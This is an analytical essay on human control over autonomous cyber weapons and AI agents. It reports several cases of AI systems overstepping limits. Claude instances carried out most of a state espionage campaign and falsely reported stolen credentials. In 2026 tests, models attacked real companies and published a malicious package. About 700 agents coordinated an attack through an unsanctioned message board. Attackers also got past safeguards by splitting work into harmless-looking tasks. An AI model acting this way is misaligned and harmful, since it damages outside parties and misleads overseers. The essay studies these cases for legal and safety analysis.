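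Human control over each onward move would stop a tool before it entered a machine that nobody had considered. Boulanin and colleagues suggest that an autonomous weapon may need less supervision while it travels than when it is armed and searching in the target area. This suits missiles better than software, because a missile normally has no effect on the towns it flies over. A program travels by running on other people's machines, which it may disrupt or leave open to other intruders.

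If an operator had to approve every move, an agent that made one move a minute would need 480 approvals in an eight-hour shift, and the operator would soon stop reading the requests. Boulanin and colleagues, building on a scale by Daniele Amoroso and others, point out that a weapon whose targets people approve without scrutiny is in effect an autonomous weapon, even if it looks remotely controlled. Each request would also travel over the command channel, where defenders might notice it. The agent could instead request approval only for moves that change the risk, such as a move from the target's network into a supplier's, but it would then have to recognise the boundary between the two networks reliably.

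### Control spread across many people

Merel Ekelhof, from whom Jensen took the example of the F-16 pilot, assesses control across the whole targeting process. As Boulanin and colleagues present her account, many people may share control over the use of force at different steps of a targeting cycle, and some of them plan the mission long before anyone activates a weapon. On this account, the pilot's lack of legal analysis does not mean that control has failed if the targeting cell has done its work.

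Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* takes a similar view and applies it to designers, commanders and operators. It argues that operators have less influence than public debate usually assumes, and in some ways the least control of anyone involved, because they tire, trust the machine too readily and may be unable to match its speed. A commander who confines a weapon to one area, one category of military objective and a limited period may control it more effectively than an operator who tries to intervene at the last moment.

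Boulanin and colleagues also want safeguards throughout the chain of command. But they insist that human involvement at earlier stages "cannot be a substitute" for control measures at the point of use, because users need those measures to make judgements about a specific attack.

The two positions overlap. Control at the point of use includes limits that a commander sets for a particular attack, so it does not require a last-second decision, and the Just Security position still includes operators who can end an engagement. The positions differ on operations in which nobody can intervene late. If control is cumulative, careful design and command decisions might make up for the lack of an operator who can intervene. For Boulanin and colleagues, they can do so only if somebody has judged the particular attack in its own circumstances.

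The distributed account is harder to apply to cyber operations than to air strikes. The members of a targeting cell and the pilot usually work on the same strike, and somebody can often recall the aircraft. The developers of a cyber tool, the team that gains access and the team that delivers the payload may work years apart and under different orders. Each may reasonably assume that another has assessed the civilian harm. Together they have control only if they share what each approved, for what purpose and on which facts.

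Armed forces already pass on some of this through rules of engagement, which are directives that set out when, how and to what degree they may use force. Boddens Hosang, a legal official at the Dutch defence ministry, argued in a personal capacity in 2021 that the traditional system can cope with autonomous weapons and cyber operations, but may eventually need rules for specific weapons rather than operators. Such a rule could apply to an implant for as long as it was in place. For example, it could forbid loading a destructive payload onto a spying implant until a commander had reviewed what the machine was now doing.

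### The espionage campaign of 2025

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), by the American AI company Anthropic, shows in unusual detail where people intervened in a largely automated operation. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group, which it attributes to the Chinese state, using its Claude models to break into networks. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases. The group's software split the operation into small tasks and gave them to several instances of Claude, which mapped networks, found and exploited weaknesses, moved between systems and sorted stolen data.

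Anthropic estimates that the AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, and that people contributed 10 to 20 per cent of the total effort. It infers this from the pace and volume of the activity, which at its peak reached several operations per second. People made four main kinds of decision. They chose the targets, approved the step from reconnaissance to exploitation, authorised the use of stolen credentials to move further into a network, and decided which data to take and keep.

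These shares measure work, and people can make most of the important decisions while doing little of it. A person who chooses the target and approves the break-in has more say than the user of a munition that circles until it finds a radar. The campaign looks like a good example of distributed control if we consider only its list of approvals.

The approvals gave people less control than the list suggests. In one example break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the exploitation. The operator relied on Claude's own report, but Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally invented them, for instance by claiming to have obtained credentials that did not work. An operator who was free to refuse could therefore still lack the information to decide well.

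Some approvals also came late. In one example of data theft, Claude worked for two to six hours, entering a database, extracting account details, creating a hidden account for later access, downloading the results and sorting them by value. A person then spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results and approving the final selection. By then the intrusion had succeeded, and the group had a lasting way back in that no operator had separately approved.

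Operators had even less influence over which systems the operation moved to next. Once they had authorised the use of stolen credentials, Claude tested where those credentials worked and chose further systems based on what it found. Operators stepped in again mainly for particularly sensitive systems. They had approved a type of move, and could not have listed most of the individual moves in advance.

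The group also seems to have handed its lasting access to other teams after collecting the intelligence it wanted. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that those teams caused damage. If one had, it would have used access that other people had approved for spying without assessing what would happen if the victim's systems stopped working.

The campaign also shows the risk of relying on safeguards built in at the design stage. Anthropic had trained Claude to avoid harmful behaviour, but the operators claimed to be running defensive tests for legitimate security firms. They also split the work so that each task looked harmless on its own. A safeguard that depends on context is weak when the users supply that context. Anthropic eventually detected the campaign and banned the accounts during a ten-day investigation. If armed forces ran a model on their own computers, no outside company could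 do this.

Copying data is not an attack in the legal sense, so the case is little help in judging whether anyone complied with the targeting rules. It is useful evidence of how a capable group divides work between people and AI, although Anthropic could observe only the group's use of Claude.

The group may have kept people involved for practical reasons. Claude's false reports meant that people had to check its results, and Anthropic regarded these reports as an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks. Models have since become more capable. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) cites British government tests of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. The model was the first to complete a simulated 32-step network intrusion from start to finish, though it struggled to penetrate a hardened and actively defended network. As agents need less human help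 to succeed, human involvement will depend more on somebody requiring it.

### The US Army's ECHOTRIBBLE programme

ECHOTRIBBLE is a US Army Cyber Command plan for AI agents that move through networks on their own and "neutralize" targets. Biddle (2026) reported the plan on 19 October 2026 in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, based on documents the command had sent to potential contractors. The documents describe the programme as primarily offensive. Neutralising could mean disabling a threat temporarily or permanently, or deleting it from the target.

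Some of the plan was already public. Stanciuc (2026), in *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE*, found records stating that the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight", including in cloud systems and air-gapped systems, which have no connection to outside networks. Slides from a June event describe software that starts from one laptop, looks for neighbouring devices and adapts a copy of itself to each kind it finds, in this case an iPad, an Apple desktop and a Windows PC.

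The organisers received 65 proposals and picked one on 8 October, without naming the company. The June slides planned a prototype for about 23 November, roughly six months after the start of work. That date was probably unrealistic, since there was still no contract when the proposal was picked in October. *Documents Reveal Military Plan for Agentic AI That Hacks U.S. Adversaries* (Pearl, 2026) noted that it was unclear whether the Army had obtained a working tool.

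The details about human control come from Biddle's documents, as reported by other outlets that do not independently confirm them. Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026) reports that the Army could program the agents with "predefined triggers" for what and where to attack, but that the agents must also be capable of "Self-Directed Behavior". Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents* adds that the agents would report back as little as possible and self-destruct after the mission.

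With predefined triggers, humans would make their main judgement before the agent's release. The value of these triggers depends on how specific they are. A trigger that identifies one device in one military headquarters is a narrow target profile that a commander can assess. With a trigger such as "servers the enemy uses for command", the agent has to decide which machines fit the description. The requirement for self-directed behaviour implies that the agent will decide something, though that might be only its route to the target.

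An agent can cause harm on the way to its target even if its trigger works perfectly. Hyrum Anderson, who heads an AI security company, asked whether an agent might disable an American water utility while passing through it to reach a command system the adversary had hidden there. In the Army's example, the software chooses the next three devices. If each copy made three more and none failed, the tool would be on 364 machines after five rounds, and a person would have chosen only the first. The slides do not propose unlimited spread, and the Army may well intend to cap it, but without a cap one human decision would soon cover more machines than the user could have assessed.

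Under the activation test of Boulanin and colleagues, an attack with such a tool would begin when somebody loaded it onto the laptop, if it could already damage whatever matched its triggers. At that moment the user would need reasonable certainty about the effects in every network the copies might reach. With only sparse reports, the user would have little chance to correct a mistake later, and in an air-gapped network there might be no reports at all. An agent that deleted itself would also leave less evidence for the post-use phase, when people are supposed to learn from its effects.

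By contrast, an Army leader named Eubank told AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, that humans are responsible for all risk today and that no agents have been "turned loose" to assume risk themselves. Eubank's group meets daily to decide which questions of risk an agent could answer. This practice is compatible with ECHOTRIBBLE as long as the programme remains a plan. But an agent in an air-gapped network could not refer a new risk to anyone, so people would have to answer every such question in advance.

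### Assessing control only at release

Release is an attractive point to assess human control because identifiable people make a decision that investigators can later reconstruct. Assessing control only at release may be enough for a short operation in a network that the users know well, because little will change before the tool acts and the users can judge the attack much as an artillery crew judges its fire.

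The same assessment has to be much stricter for a tool that runs for a long time or spreads, because the commander must judge at release everything the tool may encounter later. The longer it runs and the further it can move, the narrower its target profile has to be, and at some point no commander can be reasonably certain of the effects. An assessor who overlooked this would approve a tool because its first day was well planned, without considering what it might be doing 200 days later.

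If the assessment of human control ended at release, the duty to cancel an attack would lose much of its practical effect. Attackers must stop when it becomes apparent that a target is not military, but they are unlikely to learn this if they receive no reports. A state would also have no legal incentive to build a command channel, and would have some reason to avoid one, since a channel can expose the operation and deliver unwelcome information about civilians.

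States could also choose which event to call the release. If they chose the moment an implant is installed, officials might approve the installation in peacetime as espionage, before there was any attack to assess. If they chose the final command to the payload, the assessment would leave out the tool's earlier spread, even if that spread had already harmed civilians. Responsibility could fall on the soldier who loaded the software onto the first laptop, although others had written the triggers and decided how little oversight the tool would have.

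States could avoid these results by treating an approval as valid only while its purpose and the facts it relied on remain the same. A change from spying to damage, or a move into another organisation's network, would then require a new decision. Users can make such decisions only if they learn of the change and can still reach the tool. Otherwise, the decision to release the tool has to be good enough for the whole operation, so users must predict how it will behave in parts of a network they have never seen.

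## Predicting what a cyber tool will do in an unfamiliar network

Lists of the elements of meaningful human control over physical weapons require predictable effects. But "predictable" can mean several things, and a program that runs exactly as written can still surprise the people who release it.

### What "predictable" can mean

The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) distinguishes predictability in a narrow sense, knowing how a system carries out its task, from predictability in a broad sense, knowing the outcome of using it. An anti-personnel mine is highly predictable in the narrow sense because it explodes whenever something above a certain weight presses on it, but highly unpredictable in the broad sense because whoever lays it does not know who will step on it or when. Reliability is a separate measure of how often a system fails, so a mine that never misfires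 is perfectly reliable even though its victims are still hard to foresee.

For a cyber tool, the broad sense needs dividing again, because knowing which machines will stop is different from knowing who will suffer. That leaves three things to predict:

- **Behaviour on given inputs:** what the program does when a tester presents it with a known machine in a known state.
- **Behaviour in the target network:** which machines the program will reach there and what it will do to each of them.
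- **Consequences for people:** who depends on those machines and what happens to them if the machines stop working.

Arthur Holland Michel similarly distinguishes between whether a system performs as it did in earlier tests, whether people can anticipate its individual actions, and whether they can anticipate its effects. He does so in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study that UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, announced in *Mystery Machines* (2020).

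Suppose a tool has a single rule, which is to shut down version 6 of a certain stock-control program wherever it finds it. Testers try it on 500 laboratory machines, and it follows the rule every time. In March, operators map an army supply network and find version 6 on 40 machines, all in one depot. In April, the depot's technicians upgrade 25 of them, and a contractor connects a regional blood service that uses version 6 to track donations. When the tool runs in May, it shuts the program down on only 15 of the 40 depot machines, and also on the blood service's server, which the operators didn't know about. The tool's response to any given machine was highly predictable, but the operators' forecast of its effects on the network was wrong because they didn't know which machines were running version 6 by May.

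Even if a perfect map had shown the users the server, they could not have predicted the consequences for people without finding out whether the blood service could work from paper for a day and how much blood the local hospitals had in store. A scan can show what software a machine runs, but it seldom shows how people would cope without that software.

Users rarely have a perfect map of the network. Reconnaissance misses machines that are switched off or that operators cannot reach from their foothold. The ICRC points out that in war, users must also assume that the adversary is constantly trying to trick their systems. Network defenders can set up decoys, and if they notice an intruder, they may disconnect or reconfigure the machines the intruder has mapped.

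### What testing can establish

The most detailed proposal for testing comes from two Australian specialists in weapons law, Alec Tattersall and Damian Copeland, who contributed a chapter to the collection edited by Liivoja and Väljataga. They adapt a scheme that Copeland had earlier devised with Luke Reynoldson for weapons that use AI. It has five steps:

1. Reviewers check the code that puts legal limits into effect and, if the tool learns, the data it learns from.
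2. Testers run the tool on an isolated or virtual copy of the target machine.
3. They move it to a cyber range, a simulated network where they can vary the conditions and watch what happens to connected machines.
4. They link the range to a scale model of the physical equipment involved.
5. They try the tool, or parts of it, in a live environment that they do not control, probably without the harmful component.

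A tool that fails goes back to its programmers. Tattersall and Copeland accept that the last two steps will not always be possible.

Testing the tool on a copy of the target machine can show that it recognises the machine and has the intended effect. Testing on a cyber range can also reveal side effects, such as the shutdown of one database stopping programs on a dozen other machines. But a replica contains only what its builders know about. If the supply network had been replicated in March, the replica would have had 40 depot machines and no blood service, and the tool would have passed however many times the test was run.

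The ICRC makes the general point that testers can build a faithful simulation only if they already know all the critical scenarios, which is what they hope to learn from the simulation. Testers cannot try every input, and they do not know what share of the possible outputs they have seen.

Live tests avoid the problem of fidelity, but testing how a tool spreads on strangers' computers means entering those computers without permission. Testers could instead use networks whose owners consent, but these will mostly belong to the testers' own side and differ from the adversary's in ways that affect how the tool behaves.

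Users could instead release the tool in stages within the target's network, letting it act on a few machines and checking the results before extending its reach. Software companies do the same when they send an update to a small share of customers first. This is the only test on the real network, and it could well have exposed the April upgrades. It works only if the early machines resemble the later ones and any harm appears quickly. It also requires a working command channel, and it gives defenders time to notice the tool and change the network before the next stage. If users hold back the harmful component to avoid alerting defenders, they learn how the tool spreads but not what it will do to the machines it reaches.

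Operational experience is unlikely to fill the gap. States usually build such tools for one task, and Tattersall and Copeland expect that the tools will seldom report back when they finish. A purpose-built tool may be used only once, so its users may have no record comparable to the thousands of earlier shots behind an artillery manual.

### How small errors add up

Even a tool that tests well can be likely to go wrong somewhere if it acts on many machines. If it has a chance *p* of causing an unintended effect on each of *n* machines, the chance of at least one unintended effect is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is 0.1%, this is under 10% for 100 machines but about 95% for 3,000. To bring it down to 5% for 3,000 machines, the tool's designers would have to reduce *p* to about one in 58,000.

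Tattersall and Copeland cite an American advisory board's estimate that conventional munitions typically work 95 to 99 per cent of the time. A cyber tool that worked 99 per cent of the time would fail on an average of 30 machines if it acted on 3,000. Three thousand bombs with the same reliability would produce as many failures, but a single decision would rarely release that many bombs.

The formula assumes that failures are independent, meaning that a failure on one machine doesn't change the chance of a failure on another. This is doubtful in real networks, because organisations tend to buy machines in batches and configure them alike. Whatever causes an unintended effect on one machine may well cause it on the whole batch. The table shows how such shared failures change the results when each machine still has a 0.1% chance of an unintended effect.

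| How failures occur across 3,000 machines | Chance of at least one | Machines affected if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | About 95% | About 3 on average |
| In 30 batches of 100, each failing as a whole | About 3% | Usually 100 |
| All together or not at all | 0.1% | 3,000 |

The expected number of affected machines is three in every row. When failures are correlated, an error is much less likely but affects many more machines. A commander who considered only the chance of an error would therefore prefer the last row, even though it contains the worst outcome. Technicians can restore three servers in an afternoon, but if 3,000 fail at once, there may be no spare machines and nobody free to repair them, so the harm to civilians can grow faster than the number of failed machines.

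Correlation also weakens the evidence from tests. If failures are independent, testers need about 3,000 trials without an error to say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.1%. But if machines with the same configuration fail together, 3,000 trials on one configuration provide little more evidence than one trial. Testers then learn more from thirty different configurations than from thousands of identical machines, but they can choose the right thirty only if they know what the target network contains.

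### Nine steps of legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that have joined the Protocol to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. In practice, reviewers examine the weapon's normal or expected use. Britain has said that it reviews cyber capabilities, and the United States has said that it will review those that are weapons or parts of weapons.

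Tattersall and Copeland divide the review of an autonomous cyber capability into nine parts. They wrote with a fixed design in mind for some of these and a changing one for others, so the parts do not all hold up equally well when programmers update the tool or the tool learns:

| Part of the review | What reviewers establish | After an update or further learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Design and performance | How the tool works and what safeguards it has | Needs repeating for whatever has changed |
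| 2. Normal or expected use | The task, the target and the setting | Lapses if the tool can now act on other machines or in other ways |
| 3. Need for review | Whether this is a new weapon, means or method of warfare | Reopens, since the change may make the tool "new" again |
| 4. Specific law | Whether a treaty bans or restricts such a weapon | Usually stands |
| 5. General law | Unnecessary suffering, indiscriminate effects, proportionality, the environment, precautions | Needs repeating if the effects could differ |
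| 6. Other international law | Code left behind, neutral territory, human rights | Stands only if the tool's route and spread are unchanged |
| 7. Public interest and the Martens Clause | Future legal trends, principles of humanity, public conscience | Usually stands |
| 8. Domestic law | Whether national law lets the armed forces hold or use it | Usually stands |
| 9. Conclusion | Clearance, clearance with conditions, or refusal | Lapses with the findings it rests on |

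The parts that depend mainly on the law usually still hold after a change. For example, no treaty specifically prohibits autonomous cyber capabilities, and a software update does not alter that. A change can invalidate the parts that depend on what the tool does, including those that apply the rules protecting civilians.

Part 5 is also harder than it is for an ordinary weapon. Reviewers of a rifle ask whether soldiers can use it lawfully and presume that they will. Tattersall and Copeland argue that this presumption no longer holds when software carries out part of the targeting decision, so reviewers have to test whether the software applies the rules correctly. They suggest turning legal standards into numbers, such as 98 to 99 per cent certainty that an object is a military objective, and setting these above the legal minimum. Numbers give testers something to measure, but a program's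 stated certainty depends on the data and assumptions behind it. A program that reports 99 per cent certainty may be right much less often in a network unlike those it was tested on.

Somebody has to decide to update a tool, so an update at least gives reviewers an occasion to look again. Tattersall and Copeland think a state might not need a new review if it replaced only the component that gets the tool into a network and the tool still had the same effect on the same target. In their view, a new way of spreading, a new payload or a new target would require one. The exemption is riskier than it looks, because a component that can get into more kinds of machine also increases the number of machines on which something can go wrong, even if the payload is unchanged.

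A tool that keeps learning after release may change its methods constantly, leaving no distinct point at which a new review is due. Tattersall and Copeland therefore want review to continue through testing, training and use, and want the original decision to state what would trigger a new one. States would have to define how much change is too small to matter. Reviewers would also need to see the changed version, which they cannot do if it is running in a network from which it sends no reports. The simplest remedy is to stop the learning before release. According to the ICRC, most civilian applications already do this because learning during use leads to more errors.

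This helps less with AI agents. An agent's underlying model can stay fixed while the agent builds up a record of what it has seen and done, and that record influences its next step. Even if reviewers freeze the model, they cannot examine in advance every record the agent might accumulate.

William Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, asks in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) whether good test results are enough when nobody can say how a system arrived at its answers. The system may have reached the right answers for the wrong reasons, and the same reasoning could later lead to disaster. He expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree and to set thresholds according to the system's purpose. Testers would have to reproduce the kind, source and quantity of data that the system will encounter in use. They would also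 need a complete list of the factors that could make it perform badly, including bias and enemy hacking. Finally, they would have to check that it reliably warns its operator when it is not working as designed.

Nobody can be sure that such a list is complete. UNIDIR, presenting a 2021 report by Holland Michel, describes some failures of autonomous systems as "known unknowns", which are bound to occur but cannot be anticipated. The operator may also get no warning, because a system that has misread its surroundings may not detect that anything is wrong.

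### When AI agents misread their surroundings

In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into real systems during security tests. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three such incidents, which it had found by searching 141,006 test runs. Its fuller assessment in September added a fourth (Anthropic, 2026).

In each test, a Claude model had to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions stated that it had no internet access. The test environment, which an outside company had built, was in fact connected to the internet by mistake. Nor did the instructions specify which systems the model was allowed to touch. Each run involved between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, with these results:

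- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model went on to enter a real security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, in four separate runs.
- An internal research model broke into unrelated third-party accounts but stopped when it recognised that they were real.
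- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

The testers would have predicted that no outsider could be harmed, whatever the models did. That prediction depended entirely on the network being set up as they believed, so one configuration error invalidated it, however well they understood the models.

The models misjudged their situation in different ways. The research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and concluded that it was a full replica. Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but assumed it was a permitted target. Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it wasn't.

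In July, Anthropic treated the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models attacked real targets because they took them for part of the exercise. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards carrying on and that they had acted recklessly. Its researchers restarted the models from points in the original runs and changed the evidence they saw. When Opus 4.7 saw clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge possible harm when there was stronger evidence that the network was real, but its actions hardly changed until the proof was unambiguous. A model's behaviour therefore can't be reliably predicted when it misreads its environment, and may remain hard to predict even after the mistake is corrected.

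An agent's earlier observations also affected how it interpreted new evidence. Fresh copies of Mythos 5, which Anthropic showed individual results from the incident without the rest of the record, were much more likely to identify a real system than the model had been during the run. A test that starts an agent from a clean state may therefore be a poor guide to its judgement many hours later.

Runs of the same model varied too. The research model stopped its attack, but usually continued it when researchers restarted the model. In a later replication of the misconfigured test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. At a 30% rate, if runs are independent, a tester who tried a model five times would have about a one-in-six chance of seeing no such action, and a commander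 who used it ten times would have a 97% chance of at least one.

The behaviour would have been hard to predict from the overall figures. The three incidents reported in July involved six runs, or about one in 23,500 of those searched. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. The behaviour was rare overall but common when a task gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its intended limits. Anthropic had never tested that combination before release. An average failure rate from many test environments is a poor guide to an unfamiliar network, which may contain that combination.

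None of the models pursued a goal of its own, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything. It describes the misconduct as narrow in scope because the models kept trying to solve the exercises they had been given. This offers the user of a weapon little reassurance if the agent pursues its task on other people's machines. Anthropic also thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack, but a military agent would be told to do exactly that.

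An AI system can take unauthorised actions even without a configuration error. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, in which testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and it took a series of unauthorised actions online.

Agents can also influence one another, which undermines any estimate made by testing one agent and multiplying as if they were all independent. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in its August 2026 *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack.

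Replicas have a further weakness when the system under test can assess whether it is in one. In Anthropic's replications, the newer models took harmful actions only after their output correctly described the environment as simulated. They might behave better on a real network, or misidentify it as simulated, as Mythos 5 did. Anthropic is cautious about how far the results apply outside the laboratory. A more realistic replica would not fully resolve the doubt, because testers would still have to infer what an agent does when the consequences are real.

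Anthropic believes that the four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. Armed forces cannot isolate an offensive tool in the same way, because it has to enter someone else's network. They would need safeguards that keep it away from the wrong machines inside that network, even when it misidentifies where it is.

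## Restricting which machines a tool may act on

A commander who confines a circling munition to a square five kilometres on each side limits what it can hit. A lorry ten kilometres away is safe even if the weapon's sensors would mistake it for a radar. The limit also lets the commander have the area surveyed first. Analysts can study images of the 25 square kilometres, count the houses and find out whether a clinic is open there. Boulanin and colleagues add that forces can sometimes alter the area itself, with fences and warning signs on land or exclusion zones at sea and in the air.

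The area limit is valuable partly because it does not depend on the target profile, which Boulanin and colleagues do not think is enough on its own. They see a high risk in profiles that could match objects used by both civilians and fighters, unless the user can reliably keep all civilian objects of that type out of the area.

Computers have physical locations, but software can seldom determine them, and distance does little to limit which machines it can reach. Designers therefore have to restrict a tool by other facts about a machine. To fully replace a geographic limit, those facts would have to limit which machines the tool can act on and give its users a definite set of machines to examine before they use it.

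### Addresses, networks and languages

A tool could refuse to act on machines outside one country by checking their internet addresses against commercial databases, which estimate the country where each address is in use. But a ministry may rent servers abroad, and a travelling employee's laptop may appear to be in its home country because it connects through head office. Many machines inside organisations also use private addresses, which thousands of other organisations reuse and which do not indicate a country. Even a perfect check would let the tool act on machines in every hospital, school and household in the country, which are far too many to survey.

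Membership of a named network is a better substitute. Administrators usually group an organisation's machines under a common name, called a domain, and a tool can look for that name before it acts. This restricts the tool to machines that one organisation manages, and operators with access to the network can map many of them in advance. The check fails when a contractor connects a laptop or when the organisation runs a service for somebody else. Names are also not unique, and in one of the 2026 incidents an AI model attacked a real company because the company had the same name as the fictional target. The check has to run before every action, because ordinary business connections can carry software out of the network, as they did with the destructive NotPetya malware in 2017.

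Language and time-zone settings are much weaker evidence. In March, Krebs on Security (2026) reported on CanisterWorm, a worm from a criminal extortion group that was designed to wipe machines set to Iran's time zone or to Farsi. If a matching machine had access to a cluster, a group of servers that work together, the worm was designed to destroy the data on every server in the cluster without checking each server's settings. Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido said there was no reliable way to tell whether the worm had destroyed any data.

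Such a check would match the laptop of a Farsi speaker in Los Angeles and miss an Iranian military server that its administrators had set to English and universal time. Anyone can change these settings, and they have no bearing on whether a machine is a military objective. Users also can't survey the machines that have these settings, because nobody has a list of them.

### False matches and rare equipment

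A machine's hardware and software reveal more about what it does. A profile can specify a program, its version, a model of industrial controller or a combination of these. The number of wrong machines it matches depends on how good the profile is and how many machines the tool examines.

A tool might examine a million machines to find ten military servers. If its profile recognises all ten but also matches 0.1% of the other machines by mistake, it produces about 1,000 false matches (999,990 × 0.001). Only 10 of the roughly 1,010 matches, or about 1%, are real targets. This is an example of the base-rate problem, in which even a low error rate makes most matches false because real targets are very rare.

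| Machines examined, including ten targets | Share of other machines wrongly matched | False matches expected | Share of matches that are real targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | About 1,000 | About 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | About 10 | About 50% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | About 10 | About 50% |
| 200 | 0.1% | About 0.2 | About 98% |

Having a tool examine a hundredth as many machines helps as much as making its profile a hundred times more accurate. Limiting the tool to one mapped network is therefore worthwhile even if the profile is very good.

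Adding a second condition can also help, but only if it excludes wrong machines that the first one lets through. Suppose two unrelated conditions each match 0.1% of the wrong machines. Out of a million wrong machines, 1,000 would meet the first condition, and only one should meet both. But conditions are often related. For example, most computers set to Farsi in Iran also use Iran's time zone. If 80% of those 1,000 machines also meet the second condition, 800 false matches remain.

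A narrow profile of rare equipment avoids the problem because there are few similar machines to match by mistake. If the world has only 30 installations of a certain type and ten of them are military targets, the tool can produce at most 20 false matches, however many machines it examines. Its users might be able to identify the other 20 and find out who depends on them, which would make an advance survey possible again. The main exceptions to this limit are simulators and decoys that imitate the equipment.

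However, rare equipment is not necessarily a lawful target. A hospital's proton-therapy machine, for example, is rare and easy to recognise. Many military targets, meanwhile, are ordinary servers running ordinary software, so no profile of their configuration can be both narrow and accurate.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, the worm aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, had a very narrow target profile. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) shows that it contained two payloads. The older one was in a version submitted to a virus-scanning website in 2007. It looked for a particular model of Siemens controller with a matching configuration, then waited for a rare combination of conditions in the enrichment process. It would then close valves to raise the pressure inside the centrifuges while showing the control room a 21-second recording of normal readings. This version infected a computer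 only when somebody opened an infected project file in Siemens' engineering software, so it was unlikely to spread far beyond people who programmed such controllers.

A newer version, which dates from June 2009, changed the speed of the centrifuges instead. According to Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier*, it acted only after finding all of the following:

1. A Windows computer with Step 7, the software that engineers use to program Siemens controllers.
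2. One specific model of controller with a particular type of communication module.
3. At least 33 frequency converters, devices that set the speed of a motor, from either of two manufacturers, one in Tehran and one in Finland.
4. Converters running at between 807 and 1,210 hertz, normally for about 13 days before the first sabotage.

The payload then raised the frequency to 1,410 hertz for 15 minutes. About 27 days later, it lowered the frequency to 2 hertz and brought it back up to 1,064, which took 50 minutes in all. After that, it alternated between the two kinds of sabotage.

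The fourth condition makes the profile much more selective because it covers how the equipment is running as well as what type it is. A water company might own the right controller and dozens of the right converters, but ordinary pumps run at or near the mains frequency of 50 or 60 hertz. Few plants other than enrichment plants would run so many motors at around 1,000 hertz for days.

Even so, the profile described a type of plant rather than a single site. Langner points out that the self-spreading version could have reached secret nuclear sites that the attackers did not know about. If one of them had matched the profile, the worm might have sabotaged it. The attackers might have welcomed this, but they could not have judged who worked there or what an accident would do to those workers.

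The worm's creators also limited how it spread. A copy on a USB stick deleted itself once it had infected three computers, and an infected computer stopped copying the worm to sticks after 21 days. The worm skipped any computer whose settings contained a certain value, which Symantec thinks may have been a "do not infect" marker. It infected no new machines after 24 June 2012. It spread only between computers on the same network or through shared files and USB sticks, and never tried random internet addresses.

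By 29 September 2010, Symantec had nevertheless counted about 100,000 infected computers, with internet addresses in more than 155 countries. About 60% were in Iran, leaving about 40,000 elsewhere. Using a sample of the worm's copies, Symantec traced 12,000 infections across 1,800 domains back to five organisations, all with a presence in Iran.

The limits failed to keep the worm near Natanz because they applied to each stick or computer and not to the total number of infections. An infected computer could pass the worm to any number of sticks within its 21 days. Langner explains how the worm could have spread through trusted connections. A contractor at Natanz might take an infected laptop to another customer, such as a cement plant, where other contractors would pick up the worm and carry it further. Remote connections between company networks could then take it to other continents.

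Langner rejects the popular story that Stuxnet escaped from Natanz because of a programming error, since an infected controller held only the payload and could not pass the worm back to a computer. He thinks the creators expected and accepted infections elsewhere, because the worm sent them the names and addresses of the computers it infected. He infers that they made it spread by itself because they had lost direct access to the people who could carry it into the plant. On his account, they let the worm spread more widely and relied on the profile to limit what it did.

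The profile apparently worked. Nearly all infected computers were far from any matching controller, and nobody has publicly linked physical damage outside Iran to the worm. But the worm still harmed the machines it infected. It hid its files, took the highest privileges it could get and allowed its operators to download and run more code. Owners had to find and remove it. Symantec calls these infections likely "collateral damage". Few of them would count as attacks in themselves under the law of armed conflict, but through them the operators entered tens of thousands of machines that nobody had chosen.

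How much damage Stuxnet did at Natanz is less clear. Langner notes that nobody knows how many controllers it infected there. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* reports that up to 10% of centrifuges of this type broke every year in normal use, and that the plant's output of enriched uranium rose between November 2009 and February 2010. Stuxnet is therefore better evidence that a narrow profile can prevent unwanted damage than that a tool with such a profile can reliably cause the intended damage.

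The expiry date stopped only new infections. Langner found nothing in the worm that could disable the payload on a controller it had already infected, so sabotage there could in principle have continued after the date.

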